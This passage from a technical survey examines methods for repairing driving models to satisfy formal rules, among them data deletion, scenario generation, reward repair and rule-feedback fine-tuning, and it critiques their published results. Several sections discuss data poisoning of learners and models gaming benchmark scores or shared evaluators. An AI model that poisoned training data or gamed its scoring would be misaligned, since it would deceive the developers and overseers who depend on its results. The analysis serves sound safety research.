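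The 98 is probably a slip for 9.8, which would make the starting value 1717/9900, or about 0.17. The slip also appears in the formula, as the coefficient 4900, so it is more than a printing error in the list of traces, and the solver worked on a data set in which the car gave up and slowed down far too often.

With the corrected weight of 9.8, the published keep-weights would lower the probability to 0.012, much further than the rule requires. Dropping 83 percent of the drives in which the car started to move right, gave up and slowed down would be enough. This would remove 8 percent of all the data and lower the probability to 0.099. SRI International also reports that Data Repair becomes infeasible if it may drop less than 20 percent of the data. That is true with the weight of 98, which forces the solver to remove at least 36 percent of the total weight, but not with 9.8.

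Even for the uncorrected data, the published solution is not the smallest repair by the effort measure. Its effort is almost 5, while dropping only the second trace and a third of the fifth satisfies the same rule with an effort of about 1.6. The solver probably stopped at a local optimum.

### What the repaired data teach

Almost all the evidence the repair removed was of the car slowing down. A car that starts to move right gives up and slows down one time in five in the original data, but fewer than three times in a million in the repaired data. If the cars slowed down because another car closed the gap, that will keep happening on the road, but the model no longer includes it.

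The last two traces show that the repair keeps all the drives in which the car stayed behind the slow vehicle without slowing down, but almost none of those in which it stayed and then slowed down. A car in S3 now slows down with probability 0.00009 per step instead of 0.9, so it follows the slow vehicle for about 11,000 steps on average. Because only about one drive in 900 enters S3, the retrained chain still satisfies the main rule with its three-step limit, and it would pass a check of both rules.

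The optimiser is working correctly here, because the formula requires less slowing down and the easiest way to achieve that is to delete the drives in which the car slowed down. SRI International chose the rule to demonstrate the method. It is not a safety rule, since slowing down is usually the right response to a slow vehicle ahead. But the optimiser handles a sensible formula the same way. Given a cap on the probability of a collision, it would start with the drives that contain collisions.

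The other published case has the same problem with a perfectly reasonable requirement. Ghosh and colleagues apply Data Repair to their wireless sensor network, which has to deliver a message within 19 expected attempts, a limit that Model Repair could not meet. In the example data, 40 percent of the attempts to forward a message succeed and 60 percent fail. Let p be the keep-weight of the failures divided by that of the successes. The learned probability of forwarding is then

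0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6p)

The solver returns p = 0.00001, which deletes nearly every failure and raises the probability from 0.4 to 0.99998. It also weights traces in which two of the nodes handled a message about 19 times as heavily as traces in which they ignored one. This lowers those nodes' learned probability of ignoring a message from 0.5 to 0.05.

The retrained model meets the limit, but the real network does not. The radios still fail six times out of ten, so a successful hop takes 2.5 attempts on average, while the model predicts about one.

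### Teaching, poisoning and a test for deletions

Ghosh and colleagues took the mathematics of Data Repair from machine teaching, in the form that Mei and Zhu had used to attack a learner. The optimisation problem is the same whether an attacker or an engineer chooses the target. Both keep the changes to the data small, the attacker to avoid being noticed and the engineer to preserve what the model learned. Someone who wanted to sabotage the lane-change controller so that it rarely slows down could use the eight-trace solution unchanged.

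Ghosh and colleagues intend Data Repair to find and drop the corrupt points in a noisy data set that push the model outside its safe limits. But the optimiser has no information about which points are corrupt. It selects the points whose removal most helps the model satisfy the formula, and these may be the most accurate records in the set.

An engineer should therefore delete a trace only for a reason that would still hold if the specification were different, such as a faulty label, a recorded speed that no car could reach, or evidence that somebody inserted the trace maliciously. SRI International lists checks of this kind among its possible data adjustments, along with removing outliers. Removing outliers takes more care, because a rare event such as a car suddenly closing a gap can look like one.

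The engineer can still use the solver's output as a list of traces to inspect first, but must apply the same standard to the traces that help satisfy the rule. Suppose ten percent of the labels in the corrected eight-trace data are wrong, regardless of what the car did. If the engineer inspects only the drives in which the car slowed down and deletes the faulty ones, the learned probability of slowing down falls from 0.173 to 0.159. Deleting faulty traces everywhere would leave it at 0.173. A reviewer who doesn't know which traces the solver picked is less likely to apply an uneven standard.

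The test is meant for data that record how the world behaves. Demonstrations for a driving policy are examples to imitate, and the developer can choose what the car should imitate. It is reasonable to leave out drivers who follow too closely, even though the reason comes straight from the distance rule. Leaving them out may change how the policy drives, whereas deleting failed radio messages doesn't change how the radio performs. The same recording can supply both demonstrations and data about traffic. If a developer drops a tailgating driver from the imitation data, the model of traffic should still include how other cars reacted to that driver.

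Dropping bad demonstrations also leaves few examples in which the gap between vehicles is already too short, so a policy trained only on careful drivers may not learn to recover from that situation. Much of the recent work therefore adds data instead.

### Adding drives the policy gets wrong

One way to change the training data is counterexample-guided augmentation. A search like the one for RSS violations finds a simulated drive with negative robustness. The developer replaces the car's bad decisions in that drive with better ones, adds the corrected drive to the training set, retrains the model, and searches again. When the search stops finding violations, the policy has improved on the cases the search can reach, but this does not prove that it always satisfies the rules.

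*Lao Siji* (2026) describes a similar loop for openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. In each round, the researchers train the policy from its original weights on all the examples collected so far, then let it drive once through every training scene. They keep the states it reached before its first infraction and compute a smooth path from each one back to the right position and heading. The path takes 2, 2.5 or 3 seconds, whichever is the shortest that keeps sideways acceleration within 4 m/s². Recordings of human drivers do not contain these examples, because the humans never made the policy's mistakes. After further training on human recordings alone, openpilot still scored zero in 91 of 433 test scenes.

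In this work, the researchers only corrected target speeds upwards, because the original model's plans tended to slow towards a stop and the benchmark penalises slow driving. These corrections suit the benchmark, but they would not teach a car to brake for a slow truck. As with Data Repair, the added data are tailored to the measure the developer chose.

Developers can also generate examples close to a limit without waiting for the policy to fail. Some planners propose many paths and use a separate learned scorer to choose among them. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring*, point out that the proposals are mostly safe, so the scorer learns little about the boundary between safe and unsafe paths. They shifted recorded human paths sideways towards the edge of the road or forwards towards the vehicle ahead. Retraining the scorer with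 these paths raised the driving score of two planners by 0.4 and 0.3 points, to 90.1 and 90.4 out of 100.

### Scenarios generated from a formula

*Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses STL to describe dangerous scenes. A language model drafts the formula from a description of an event, such as a car cutting in at a short gap, and a program checks it. A solver then changes an existing traffic scene as little as possible to satisfy the formula.

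Each clause of the formula belongs to one vehicle, and the solver may change only that vehicle's path to satisfy the clause. For a cut-in, the solver first changes the path of the other car, the attacker, while the test car drives on without reacting. It then holds the attacker's path fixed and computes the test car's response, which may begin only after the attack becomes visible. The planner learns to imitate this response.

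With these restrictions, 71 percent of 400 attempts gave a valid scenario according to independent checks. The rate fell to 1 percent when Zeng and colleagues let the test car's safety clauses move the attacker too, because the easiest way to keep the test car safe was to move the attacker out of the way. The eight-trace repair went wrong in the same way, by removing the inconvenient events to satisfy the formula. Stating explicitly what each clause may change prevents this in the scenarios, and Data Repair needs something similar.

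Zeng and colleagues then continued training an existing network, Diffusion Planner, on a mixture of its old data and generated motorway scenarios, with the generated scenarios making up a ninth of the examples. They repeated each training run three times. In the table, a failure is a collision that is the car's fault or a departure from the drivable area. The ordinary scenes are the original versions of the dangerous ones, before the solver edited them. Progress is the distance covered relative to the recorded driver, and the table compares it with the progress of a planner trained only on the old data.

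| Added data | Failures, dangerous scenes | Failures, ordinary scenes | Change in progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8% | 5.4% | – |
| Unedited scenes | 40.5% | 4.9% | +0.013 |
| Generated scenarios | 34.0% | 3.3% | −0.011 |
| Same, response keeps a 1.5 s gap | 26.7% | 1.8% | −0.037 |
| Same, and the vehicle ahead brakes harder | 24.2% | 1.8% | −0.042 |

Adding more ordinary data made the planner worse in dangerous scenes. Adding the generated scenarios helped a little, and adding one clause to the formula for the test car's response helped much more. The clause requires a gap of 1.5 seconds to the vehicle ahead, or 30 metres at 20 m/s. With the same 1.5-second gap, scenarios from a simpler generator with hand-tuned weights reduced failures further, to 21.7 percent, but the planner trained on them also lost the most progress. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the gap in the examples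 matters more than how the scenarios are generated.

The first row probably understates how well the planner does without added data, because the dangerous test scenes were chosen partly for being hard for that planner. This doesn't affect the comparison between kinds of generated data. The best planner in the table still fails in almost a quarter of the dangerous scenes, even though its generated training examples satisfy the formula. Training on examples that obey a rule makes a network more likely to obey it, but doesn't guarantee that it will in a new scene.

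### Searching the logs

Generated scenes may differ from real traffic, so engineers who find a risky situation often search their recordings for more examples of it. Mell, Bastani and colleagues (2023) automate writing these searches in *Synthesizing Trajectory Queries from Examples*. A query in their system, Quivr, combines basic conditions that must hold in sequence or at the same time. For example, it can look for a car that turns into a lane behind another car already in that lane. Quivr resembles STL and can be extended to include it, but its conditions apply to stretches of a recording as well as to single moments.

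Choosing thresholds is the difficult part, and it can take an expert up to an hour for one query. With Quivr, the user labels a few recordings as matches or non-matches, and the program searches for queries and thresholds that fit the labels. It can rule out many thresholds at once because raising a threshold can only make a query stricter.

Suppose the query is "speed at least a, then speed at least b". A recording with speeds of 0.5 and then 0.8 should match, and one with 0.9 and then 0.6 should not. The matching recording requires a to be at most 0.5 and b at most 0.8. The other recording's first speed satisfies any such a, so b must be above 0.6 to exclude it. Quivr computes these boundaries directly, using minimum and maximum rules like those for robustness, which made it five times faster than the best earlier method of this kind. If several queries still fit, it prompts the user to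 label another recording.

For a model such as the lane-change chain, the engineer's search criteria can affect the estimated transition probabilities. Cars rarely stay behind the slow vehicle at their old speed (state S3), so the engineer could search for more cars in that state and count everything they did next. But if the engineer searched only for cars that slowed down from S3, the estimated probability of slowing down from that state would rise to one.

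The extra drives are also valid only for that one state. In 1,000 drives through the chain, 20 cars go directly from S0 to S3. If the engineer adds 100 such drives from a search and counts all their moves, the estimated probability of going from S0 to S3 rises from 0.02 to 0.11, although the controller has not changed.

### Choosing among recorded drives

Developers of large driving networks usually have more recordings than they can train on. Recent experiments measure the benefit of a selection with the Extended Predictive Driver Model Score (EPDMS). It multiplies four rule checks, on collisions, staying in the drivable area, driving direction and traffic lights, by a weighted average for progress, time to collision, lane keeping and comfort. A serious violation can therefore bring the score for a scene down to zero. (Developers can also train on such scores directly.)

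Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, group ten-second clips by city and train a planner on a few small samples from each group. They fit a curve to each city's results,

gain = a (1 − e^(−n/τ))

where n is the number of added clips, a is the largest gain the city can give, and τ describes how quickly the gain levels off. Their method, MOSAIC, then adds one clip at a time from the city with the highest expected gain for the next clip. It began with Boston and Singapore, drew more and more on Pittsburgh after about 500 clips, and started to take clips from Las Vegas after about 2,500.

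The MOSAIC experiments started with 1,000 clips and drew additional ones from a pool of 31,539. Adding 4,000 clips raised the score from 72.0 to 84.3 when MOSAIC selected them and to 80.4 when they were selected at random. MOSAIC matched the random selection's score with less than a fifth as many clips. Selecting the clips for which the planner's output was most uncertain, a common approach, gave only 73.5. In a smaller, more carefully selected collection of 4,141 clips, MOSAIC matched the score of the full collection using 2,400 clips.

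The method assumes that clips from one city don't change the value of clips from another, which Dimlioglu and colleagues acknowledge may be wrong if the groups are poorly chosen. The largest improvement was in a basic rule, staying in the drivable area. The planner followed it in 83.9 percent of test scenes before the selection and 93.6 percent after, so it still broke the rule in about one scene in 16.

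Xu and colleagues estimate the value of each individual drive, which is known as data attribution. They ask what would happen to the trained network if one drive counted slightly more. Let q be the gradient of the training loss for that drive, meaning the direction in which the loss rises fastest as the parameters change, and let H be the matrix of second derivatives of the loss over the whole training set. A small extra weight η then moves the parameters by about

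−η H⁻¹ q

Multiplying this shift by the gradient for a test scene shows whether the drive would help or hurt there. PAD adds up these effects over a separate set of scenes. It weights scenes positively where the planner already drives better than average and negatively where it drives worse, so it favours drives that reinforce the planner's good behaviour. H is too large to invert for a real network, so the program uses compressed gradients and a simpler matrix.

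To test the estimates, they sorted the synthetic drives into five groups by estimated value and retrained the planner without each group in turn. The score with all the drives was 84.3. Removing either of the two lowest-value groups raised it, by 0.7 and 1.4 points, and removing the highest-value group lowered it by 1.3. The estimates were right about which groups were harmful, but this test doesn't show that the value of any single drive is accurate.

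Adding the best quarter of the synthetic drives to the real ones raised the score of one planner, DiffusionDrive, from 84.8 to 88.3. A random quarter raised it to only 85.7, and all the synthetic drives to 85.5. When Xu and colleagues valued the same drives for three planners, the best quarters for any two planners overlapped by about 15 percent of their combined size, barely more than the 14 percent expected for two random quarters. A developer who replaces the planner therefore has to select the drives again.

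They also counted the test scenes in which added data made a planner worse than training on real drives alone. This happened in 32 to 51 percent of scenes with all the synthetic drives, depending on the planner, and in 12 to 13 percent with the best quarter of them. A planner's average score can therefore rise even though it does worse in about one scene in eight, so a rule that the old planner satisfied in a scene needs checking again after retraining.

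### Waymo and the school buses

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, and wait until the signals are off. In 2025, robotaxis operated by Alphabet's Waymo repeatedly broke this rule. Waymo reported to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), that cars stopped or stopping for a bus would in some circumstances drive on before the signals were off.

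The rule's formula needs the operator "until", because a car that stops and then drives past the flashing lights satisfies "eventually stopped" but violates "does not pass until the signals are off".

The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that five of them happened after Waymo assured the district, in a letter of 5 November, that software updates were in place. The district asked Waymo to stop driving during school transport hours. Koopman's *The Waymo School Bus Problem* reports that Waymo declined. *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (Khanna, 2025) reports that the company had updated all affected cars by 17 November. Waymo filed the formal recall on 10 December.

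Waymo also collected targeted data. In early December the district offered its buses and a parking lot, and Waymo brought two cars to test with seven buses from different manufacturers, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. In a statement quoted in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, Waymo said that the two had jointly collected data on light patterns and conditions, that it was reviewing what it had learned, and that its performance had already improved materially since the software changes. It did not say whether it had retrained a network on the data. The collection came after the November update, so the data could not have contributed to that update's results.

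The violations continued, and the National Transportation Safety Board is investigating an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 in which a remote assistant answered "No" to a query from the car about a school bus. Better training data for the driving model would not necessarily have prevented the incident, because the remote assistant, not the model, made the mistake.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo cars to find out whether the update was adequate. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished the update (Coglianese, 2026, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). The inquiry is not a finding against the company. The count shows that the update did not end the violations, but not whether their rate fell, because the period after the update is much longer than the one before it.

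Waymo replies that it has received no citation involving a school bus since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). But a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records and reports it, and this figure comes without the number of school buses the cars met. To show with 95 percent confidence that its cars illegally pass fewer than one signalling bus in 1,000, Waymo would need 2,995 independent encounters in a row without a violation, all after the latest relevant update.

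## Changing the reward or training with rule feedback

Many developers train driving policies to maximize reward, so they can also correct a policy by changing the reward. Reward Repair, the third repair in TML, does this for small decision processes. Later researchers have used rules as training feedback for neural networks, but the gains are harder to interpret.

### Inferring a reward

It is hard to write a good reward by hand, so engineers often infer one from an expert's driving. This is called inverse reinforcement learning. They assume, as in the earlier example of overtaking a van, that the reward of a state is a weighted sum of its features. In the version that Ghosh and colleagues use, the expert follows a path with a probability proportional to

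exp(total reward along the path) × (probability of the transitions on the path)

so the expert usually takes a path with a high reward but sometimes takes a worse one. The estimated weights are those that make the recorded demonstrations most probable. Many different weights can explain a few demonstrations about equally well, and the demonstrations may contain no information about situations that the expert avoided.

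### The overtaking example

The table shows the ten road positions in the overtaking example. The eleventh state, S10, stands for leaving the road or failing to return to the right lane.

| Lane | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | S5 | S6 | S7 | S8 | S9 |
| Right | S0, start | S1 | S2, the van | S3 | S4, target |

The expert drives forward to S1, moves left to S6, passes the van, and returns from S8 to S3 before reaching the target. From this one demonstration, Ghosh and colleagues inferred the reward

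0.38 × lane + 0.29 × distance from the nearest unsafe state + 1.21 × target

The best action in S1 under this reward is to drive into the van, probably because a collision doesn't end the drive in this model. S2 has the same three actions as its neighbours, so a car can drive through the van and reach the target in three moves, while going round takes five. The target also has by far the largest weight.

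The repair looks for the smallest change to the weights θ that makes moving left in S1 better than driving forward:

minimise |θ* − θ| such that Q(S1, left) > Q(S1, forward)

Q(s, a) is the expected total reward if a car takes action a in state s and then acts as well as possible. The published solution raises the second weight from 0.29 to 0.39 and leaves the others unchanged. Under the new weights, the best policy moves left in S1. Ghosh and colleagues don't give the feature values, so readers can't check whether 0.10 is the smallest change that works.

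The rule is "the car never enters S2", but the constraint in this optimisation problem is a single inequality between two actions, not a temporal formula. The researchers picked the inequality by hand once they knew which decision was wrong. It doesn't prevent the car from entering S2 by moving right from S7, though the repaired policy happens to drive forward there. Following the printed policy from each state shows that, if every action has its intended effect, a car starting anywhere except S2 or S10 reaches the target without hitting the van. An engineer needs to check the whole policy this way because the inequality alone doesn't guarantee that the car obeys the rule.

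From the starting state S0, the unrepaired policy moves left at once, drives past the van and returns to the right lane from S9, without ever entering S1. A model checker that starts from S0 would therefore pass it, and the TML procedure would release it without a repair. The fault affects only a car that is already in S1, for example because it detected the van late. The engineer has to check the rule from S1 as well to find the fault.

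Changing the weights is also an indirect way to fix this fault. The engineer could remove the shortcut through the van by making S2 a state that the car can't leave.

### Reweighting whole drives

Ghosh and colleagues also describe a more general version for rules about complete paths. It starts with the probability P that the learned reward gives each path, and looks for new probabilities P′ that stay as close to P as possible while satisfying the rules. The solution is

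P′(path) = P(path) × exp(−λ × violations) / Z

where λ is the importance of the rule and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose 20 percent of drives break a rule once. With λ = 1, their share falls to 8.4 percent, with λ = 3 to 1.2 percent, and with λ = 5 to 0.17 percent. A bound of 1 percent requires λ to be above 3.2. The share reaches zero only as λ grows without limit.

Like the other two repairs, reweighting can change the probability of events that the car doesn't control. Suppose a car follows a truck closely in half of all drives, the truck brakes suddenly in one drive in ten, and the car hits it whenever both happen. The probability of a collision is 5 percent. An infinite λ removes all the collisions. The car still follows closely in 47.4 percent of the remaining drives, and the truck never brakes suddenly in any of those. On the road it still would, so a car that follows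 closely that often would have a collision in 4.7 percent of drives. Most of the apparent improvement comes from assuming that the truck never brakes suddenly when the car is close behind it.

Ghosh and colleagues then estimate a new reward from the reweighted paths, but this reward may not reproduce them. It is still a sum over the states that the car visits, so it doesn't depend on their order. For example, a rule may require a car to signal before it changes lane. A car that signals afterwards breaks the rule, but it gets the same reward as a car that obeys if both visit the same states. The engineer can solve this by adding "has already signalled" to the state, though this makes the model larger. Either way, the engineer needs to check the policy again after changing the reward.

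This version accepts rules in propositional, first-order and linear temporal logic, but Ghosh and colleagues don't extend it to PCTL, so an engineer who wants a rule to hold with probability above 0.99 has to adjust λ and check the result.

### Trusted Neural Networks

A neural network can learn from a similar penalty if the developer adds it to the training loss. Ghosh, Mercier and colleagues (2018), in *Trusted Neural Networks for Safety-Constrained Autonomous Control*, tried this in TORCS, a car-racing simulator. Their network has a set of shared layers and two branches, called heads. The data head learns to predict steering and acceleration from camera images and sensor readings. The logic head gives each rule a truth value between 0 and 1. Training minimises

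data loss + λ × logic loss

so λ again sets the importance of the rules.

Neither of the two rules involved time. A car near the right edge of the track must steer left, and a car near the left edge must steer right. If the steering is wrong by a fraction x of its range, the truth value is 1 − x². An error of a tenth of the range lowers the truth value by only 0.01, and the training signal to correct it weakens as the error shrinks. The logic head also counts a rule as satisfied if the data never meet its condition, so a network trained only on cars in the middle of the track would learn nothing from either rule.

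Ghosh and colleagues collected training data by recording a simple controller on ten tracks without other cars. Raising λ reduced both the steering error and a danger measure that sums the sizes of violations near the edges, but setting it too high made training worse, especially for the logic head. The researchers report these results only as graphs.

The only violation probability they published comes from a separate toy experiment, which adds a penalty to the loss of a small network without a logic head. The road has ten positions and an obstacle. In the training data, the driver takes the right action 80 percent of the time and each of the two wrong actions 10 percent of the time. After ordinary training, the network reproduced this noise and turned off the road at the first position with a probability of about 0.1. Adding the penalty with λ = 1 reduced this probability to 0.0093.

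The rule required the probability of leaving the road to be zero. With a probability of 0.0093 per decision, a car that makes 100 independent decisions of this kind has a 61 percent chance of leaving the road at least once. A larger λ would lower the probability further. The training data also contain examples of driving straight into the obstacle, which the penalty doesn't cover.

SRI International's patent application on the method, *Trusted Neural Network System* by Ghosh, Jha and colleagues (2020), extends the logic head to STL. One example rule requires the speed to be below 22 mph whenever the steering angle is above 0.2. The application reports the same experiments, which don't use temporal rules.

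### Robustness as a reward

STL robustness measures by how much a drive satisfies a rule, so it is a natural reward. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Mair and colleagues, 2025) used it for three German motorway rules. The rules require a car to keep a safe distance, drive no faster than the traffic to its left, and be in the rightmost lane at a no-overtaking sign.

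The planner looks two seconds ahead, so it can detect a violation too late to avoid it. For example, a car overtaking a long truck may obey the sign rule throughout those two seconds, yet already be unable to return to its lane before the sign. To prevent such violations, the researchers trained a network, called a critic, to estimate the total future reward from each state. The planner uses this estimate when it compares paths.

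The robustness of an "always" rule is its lowest margin over the drive, but if the reward adds up the margins, large ones can offset a violation. In the earlier distance example, the margins at three moments were 4.625, 1.625 and −1.375 metres, which add up to 4.875. A car that keeps a steady margin of one metre never breaks the rule but gets only 3, so a policy that maximises the sum would choose the drive with the violation.

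Huang and colleagues encountered a different problem with summing rewards. A car near its destination has fewer steps left in which to collect reward, so the critic gives those states lower values. To encourage the car to arrive, they added a reward for progress, with a weight of 8 compared with 10 for the rule. However, enough progress can then outweigh a violation.

Huang and colleagues mostly report graphs of reward and maps of the critic's estimates. They don't report how often the cars broke each rule, so the results don't establish that training reduced violations. For a sign at the 300-metre mark, the estimates start to fall at about 230 metres, while the comparison planner reacts at 250. However, the critic received the sign's position from 100 metres away and the planner from only 50, which may explain part of the difference. For the distance rule, the average reward fell from about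 300 to 150 early in training and stayed there.

Other researchers have worked on rewards for all STL formulas, as in *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026), which is about control in general.

### Feedback from a model checker

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback*, Yang, Bhatt and colleagues (2023) asked Llama 2, an open seven-billion-parameter model, for the steps of driving tasks such as turning right at a traffic light. They then prompted it to restate the steps in a fixed vocabulary, and a program turned them into a small state machine. The model checker NuSMV combined this state machine with a model of the intersection and tested the result against 15 temporal-logic rules.

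In one early plan, the car looks for traffic from the left, then looks for pedestrians, then turns. NuSMV found a counterexample in which the light turns red again and another car approaches from the left while the first car waits for a pedestrian. The first car then turns without looking left again.

The researchers compared pairs of plans for the same task and preferred the one that satisfied more rules. They then trained the model on about 3,000 pairs with direct preference optimization, which makes preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones. The share of the 15 rules that the plans satisfied rose from 60 percent to more than 90 percent. It also rose on tasks that were not in the training data. When the researchers ran the plans in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, compliance improved for all five rules they reported.

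Counting how many rules a plan breaks treats all rules as equally important, so a plan that breaks only the pedestrian rule ranks above one that breaks two minor rules. Ranking the rules by importance would prevent this. The pedestrian rule is also weak because it only requires the car to stop eventually if there is a pedestrian, so a car that stops after hitting the pedestrian satisfies it.

As printed, the improved right-turn plan has the car check the traffic light but then turn whatever colour it shows. The plan passes every rule, so apparently none of them requires a stop before turning right on red. Yang and colleagues used the same 15 rules to rank the training pairs and to score the result, so their test covers new tasks but not new rules. Keeping a few rules out of training would show whether the model had learned to drive more carefully or only to pass the rules it was trained on.

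Later work varies how the feedback reaches the model. *Joint Verification and Refinement of Language Models for Safety-Constrained Planning* (2024) describes repeatedly training the model on plans that passed the check, without human labels. *LAD-VF* (2025) presents a method that edits the model's prompts and leaves its weights unchanged. The method's loss is the fraction of rules broken, so breaking three of 15 rules gives a loss of 0.2.

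### Fine-tuning on the Highway Code

Vision-language-action models take in images and text and output driving commands directly, so there is no written plan to check. Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026), in *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, gave such a model feedback on its individual actions. They first trained a model with two billion parameters to imitate an automated driver on about 20,000 images from CARLA. They then continued with reinforcement learning, using three checks based on the UK Highway Code:

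- Speed must stay below the strictest of several limits, which depend on the road, other road users, the weather and visibility.
- The following distance must be at least a basic stopping distance multiplied by the largest applicable factor, for example for a wet road.
- The car must start to slow down when it has to give way to pedestrians or cyclists in certain situations at junctions and crossings.

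For each image, the program tries four slightly different actions and predicts where each would take the car a moment later. An action scores +1 for each applicable rule it satisfies and −1 for each one it breaks. The reward is the average of these scores, plus a small bonus for the share of rules satisfied, minus a penalty for departing from the automated driver's action. Training makes actions with above-average rewards more likely. If all four actions break a rule, comparing them gives no information about how to satisfy it.

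Because of the averaging, the penalty for a violation depends on which other rules apply. Failing to give way lowers the reward by 2.05 if no other rule applies, but by only 0.68 if the speed and distance rules also apply and the car satisfies them.

The table shows results for the best of three training methods. The individual rates are converted from published scores that range from −1 to +1, and they count only images in which the rule applies.

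| Check | Passed after imitation | Passed after rule feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 96.0% | 100% |
| Following distance | 87.3% | 89.9% |
| Giving way | 0% | 100% |
| All checks | 92.9% | 97.6% |

Before the rule feedback, the model failed every check on giving way but still passed 92.9 percent overall. If the overall figure pools all the checks, at most about 7 percent of them were on giving way, and the other rates suggest the share is closer to 1 percent. A developer who looked only at the overall rate could miss that the car never slowed for pedestrians.

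The perfect score for giving way also means only that the car began the required deceleration each time, whether or not it avoided a collision. In the published equations, the model outputs throttle and steering but no brake, so it is unclear how quickly the car can slow down. The check also covers only a moment ahead and doesn't require the car to wait until the pedestrian has crossed.

The distance rule hardly improved. The published scores exactly match 20 violations in 158 images before the rule feedback and 16 afterwards, an improvement of only four images if those are the real counts.

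Dagda and colleagues also retrained the model with a different rule left out of the reward each time. They conclude that each rule mainly teaches the behaviour it describes. Their figures support this for distance but not for giving way. Leaving out the distance rule raised distance violations from 5.9 to 8.0 percent, although the scores in the table imply 10.1 percent instead of 5.9, and the researchers don't explain the difference. Giving-way violations rose from zero to 6.1 percent without the rule on giving way, but also to 5.4 percent without the speed rule and 4.4 percent without the distance rule.

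No run omitted all three rules. Such a run would help separate the effect of the rules from the effect of further training on the automated driver's actions. That training clearly mattered, because the average throttle error fell from 47 to 19 percent during the same stage.

### Who checks the checker

The rules use predicates such as "the road is wet" and "a pedestrian is crossing". Dagda and colleagues get these from a second vision-language model, which they leave unchanged. They don't report this model's accuracy, although they could have measured it against CARLA's own record of the road and everyone on it.

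One result suggests that the model mislabels some road conditions. The researchers describe their data as clear and rainy weather, yet their largest improvement on the speed rule, from 43.6 to 100 percent, is for icy roads. The model probably labelled some wet roads as icy, so the car learned to slow down when there was no ice. This makes the car more cautious, but labelling icy roads as wet would make it less safe.

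The same scene-labelling model and rule checks produce both the training reward and the test results. If 100 pedestrians are crossing and the labelling model misses ten of them, the rule on giving way doesn't apply in those ten cases. The car then gets no reward for slowing down in training and no violation for driving on in the test, so it can score 100 percent while giving way to only 90 pedestrians. The driving model and the labelling model are both from the Qwen family, so they may well miss the same people. Scoring the test with CARLA's own record would expose these cases.

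A stricter reward can also make the car too cautious. With the best method, the car braked in 38.7 percent of straight driving and accelerated in only 4 percent. With the other two, it braked in about 30 percent. The reward has no term for completing the journey, and a stationary car satisfies the speed rule, so only the penalty for departing from the automated driver's actions discourages the model from stopping too often.

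### Training on the test score

Many developers of larger driving models use a benchmark's score directly as the reward. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) warns that a combined score can rise because the model exploits an easy component, and recommends checking each component separately. In one experiment, *DriveReward* (2026) added a learned reward model's predictions to a rule-based reward. The driving model's success rate rose from 25.0 to 27.2 percent, but its comfort score fell from 14.8 to 11.4.

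Some weaknesses are visible in the scoring formula before any training. *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a score that compares a planned path with paths that people have rated, but only at three and five seconds, so a model could stray between those times without losing points. The score also uses whichever rated path gives the best result, so a model can learn to match the easiest one. The researchers kept the official score for the test but trained with a reward that checks the path every second and averages over the rated paths with fixed weights. This closes both loopholes, though there may be others.

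Tests on recorded scenes also leave out how the car's actions change what happens next. In the NAVSIM benchmark, a program follows the planner's four-second path while the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements, as *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026) explains. In Bench2Drive, the model drives continuously in simulated traffic that reacts to it. Only three policies in Yang and colleagues' survey have results on both Bench2Drive and the first version of NAVSIM.

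| Policy | NAVSIM score | Bench2Drive success rate |
|---|---|---|
| EvaDrive | 94.9 | 40.5% |
| DriveDPO | 90.0 | 30.6% |
| AutoVLA | 89.1 | 57.7% |

The policy with the lowest NAVSIM score has the highest success rate in reactive traffic. Three policies are too few to establish a pattern, and the developers may have trained separate versions for the two benchmarks. But the table gives little reason to assume that a better score on recorded scenes means better driving.

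Dagda and colleagues also tested on recorded images and leave driving in the simulator to future work. Their result is good evidence that the model breaks the three encoded rules less often on similar images, as judged by the same evaluator, but it doesn't give a failure rate for a whole drive. If 2.4 percent of checks fail and the failures are independent, a drive with 30 checks has a 52 percent chance of at least one violation. With the same overall pass rate, the failures could instead cluster in a few difficult drives, leaving most drives with no violations and the difficult ones with more.

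A developer can also apply the rule while the car drives. In *Diverse Controllable Diffusion Policy with Signal Temporal Logic* (2025), a network proposes 64 paths at every step, and the car takes the first action of the path with the highest robustness. For plans written as text, a model checker can reject any plan that breaks a rule. In both cases, training helps by making acceptable proposals more common. If all 64 paths break the rule, the car would still take the best of them, so it also needs a safe fallback action.

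## Repairing a neural controller with a proof

Rule feedback can make a network's violations rarer, but the trained network still needs to be checked, and the method for Markov chains doesn't apply to it. Model Repair starts from a small table of transition probabilities, which a model checker can turn into a formula with a few unknowns. A neural controller instead maps measurements, such as a gap of 31.7 metres and a closing speed of 4.2 m/s, to an action, such as how hard to brake. None of its weights is the probability of an event, and changing one weight can alter the action in many traffic situations. Repairing a Markov chain that summarises the network's driving would leave those weights unchanged.

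### Correcting a network's outputs

Early repair methods with proofs treat the network as a function from inputs to outputs and ignore what happens after each output. In *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) look for the smallest change to one layer's weights that makes the network's outputs acceptable on a given list of inputs.

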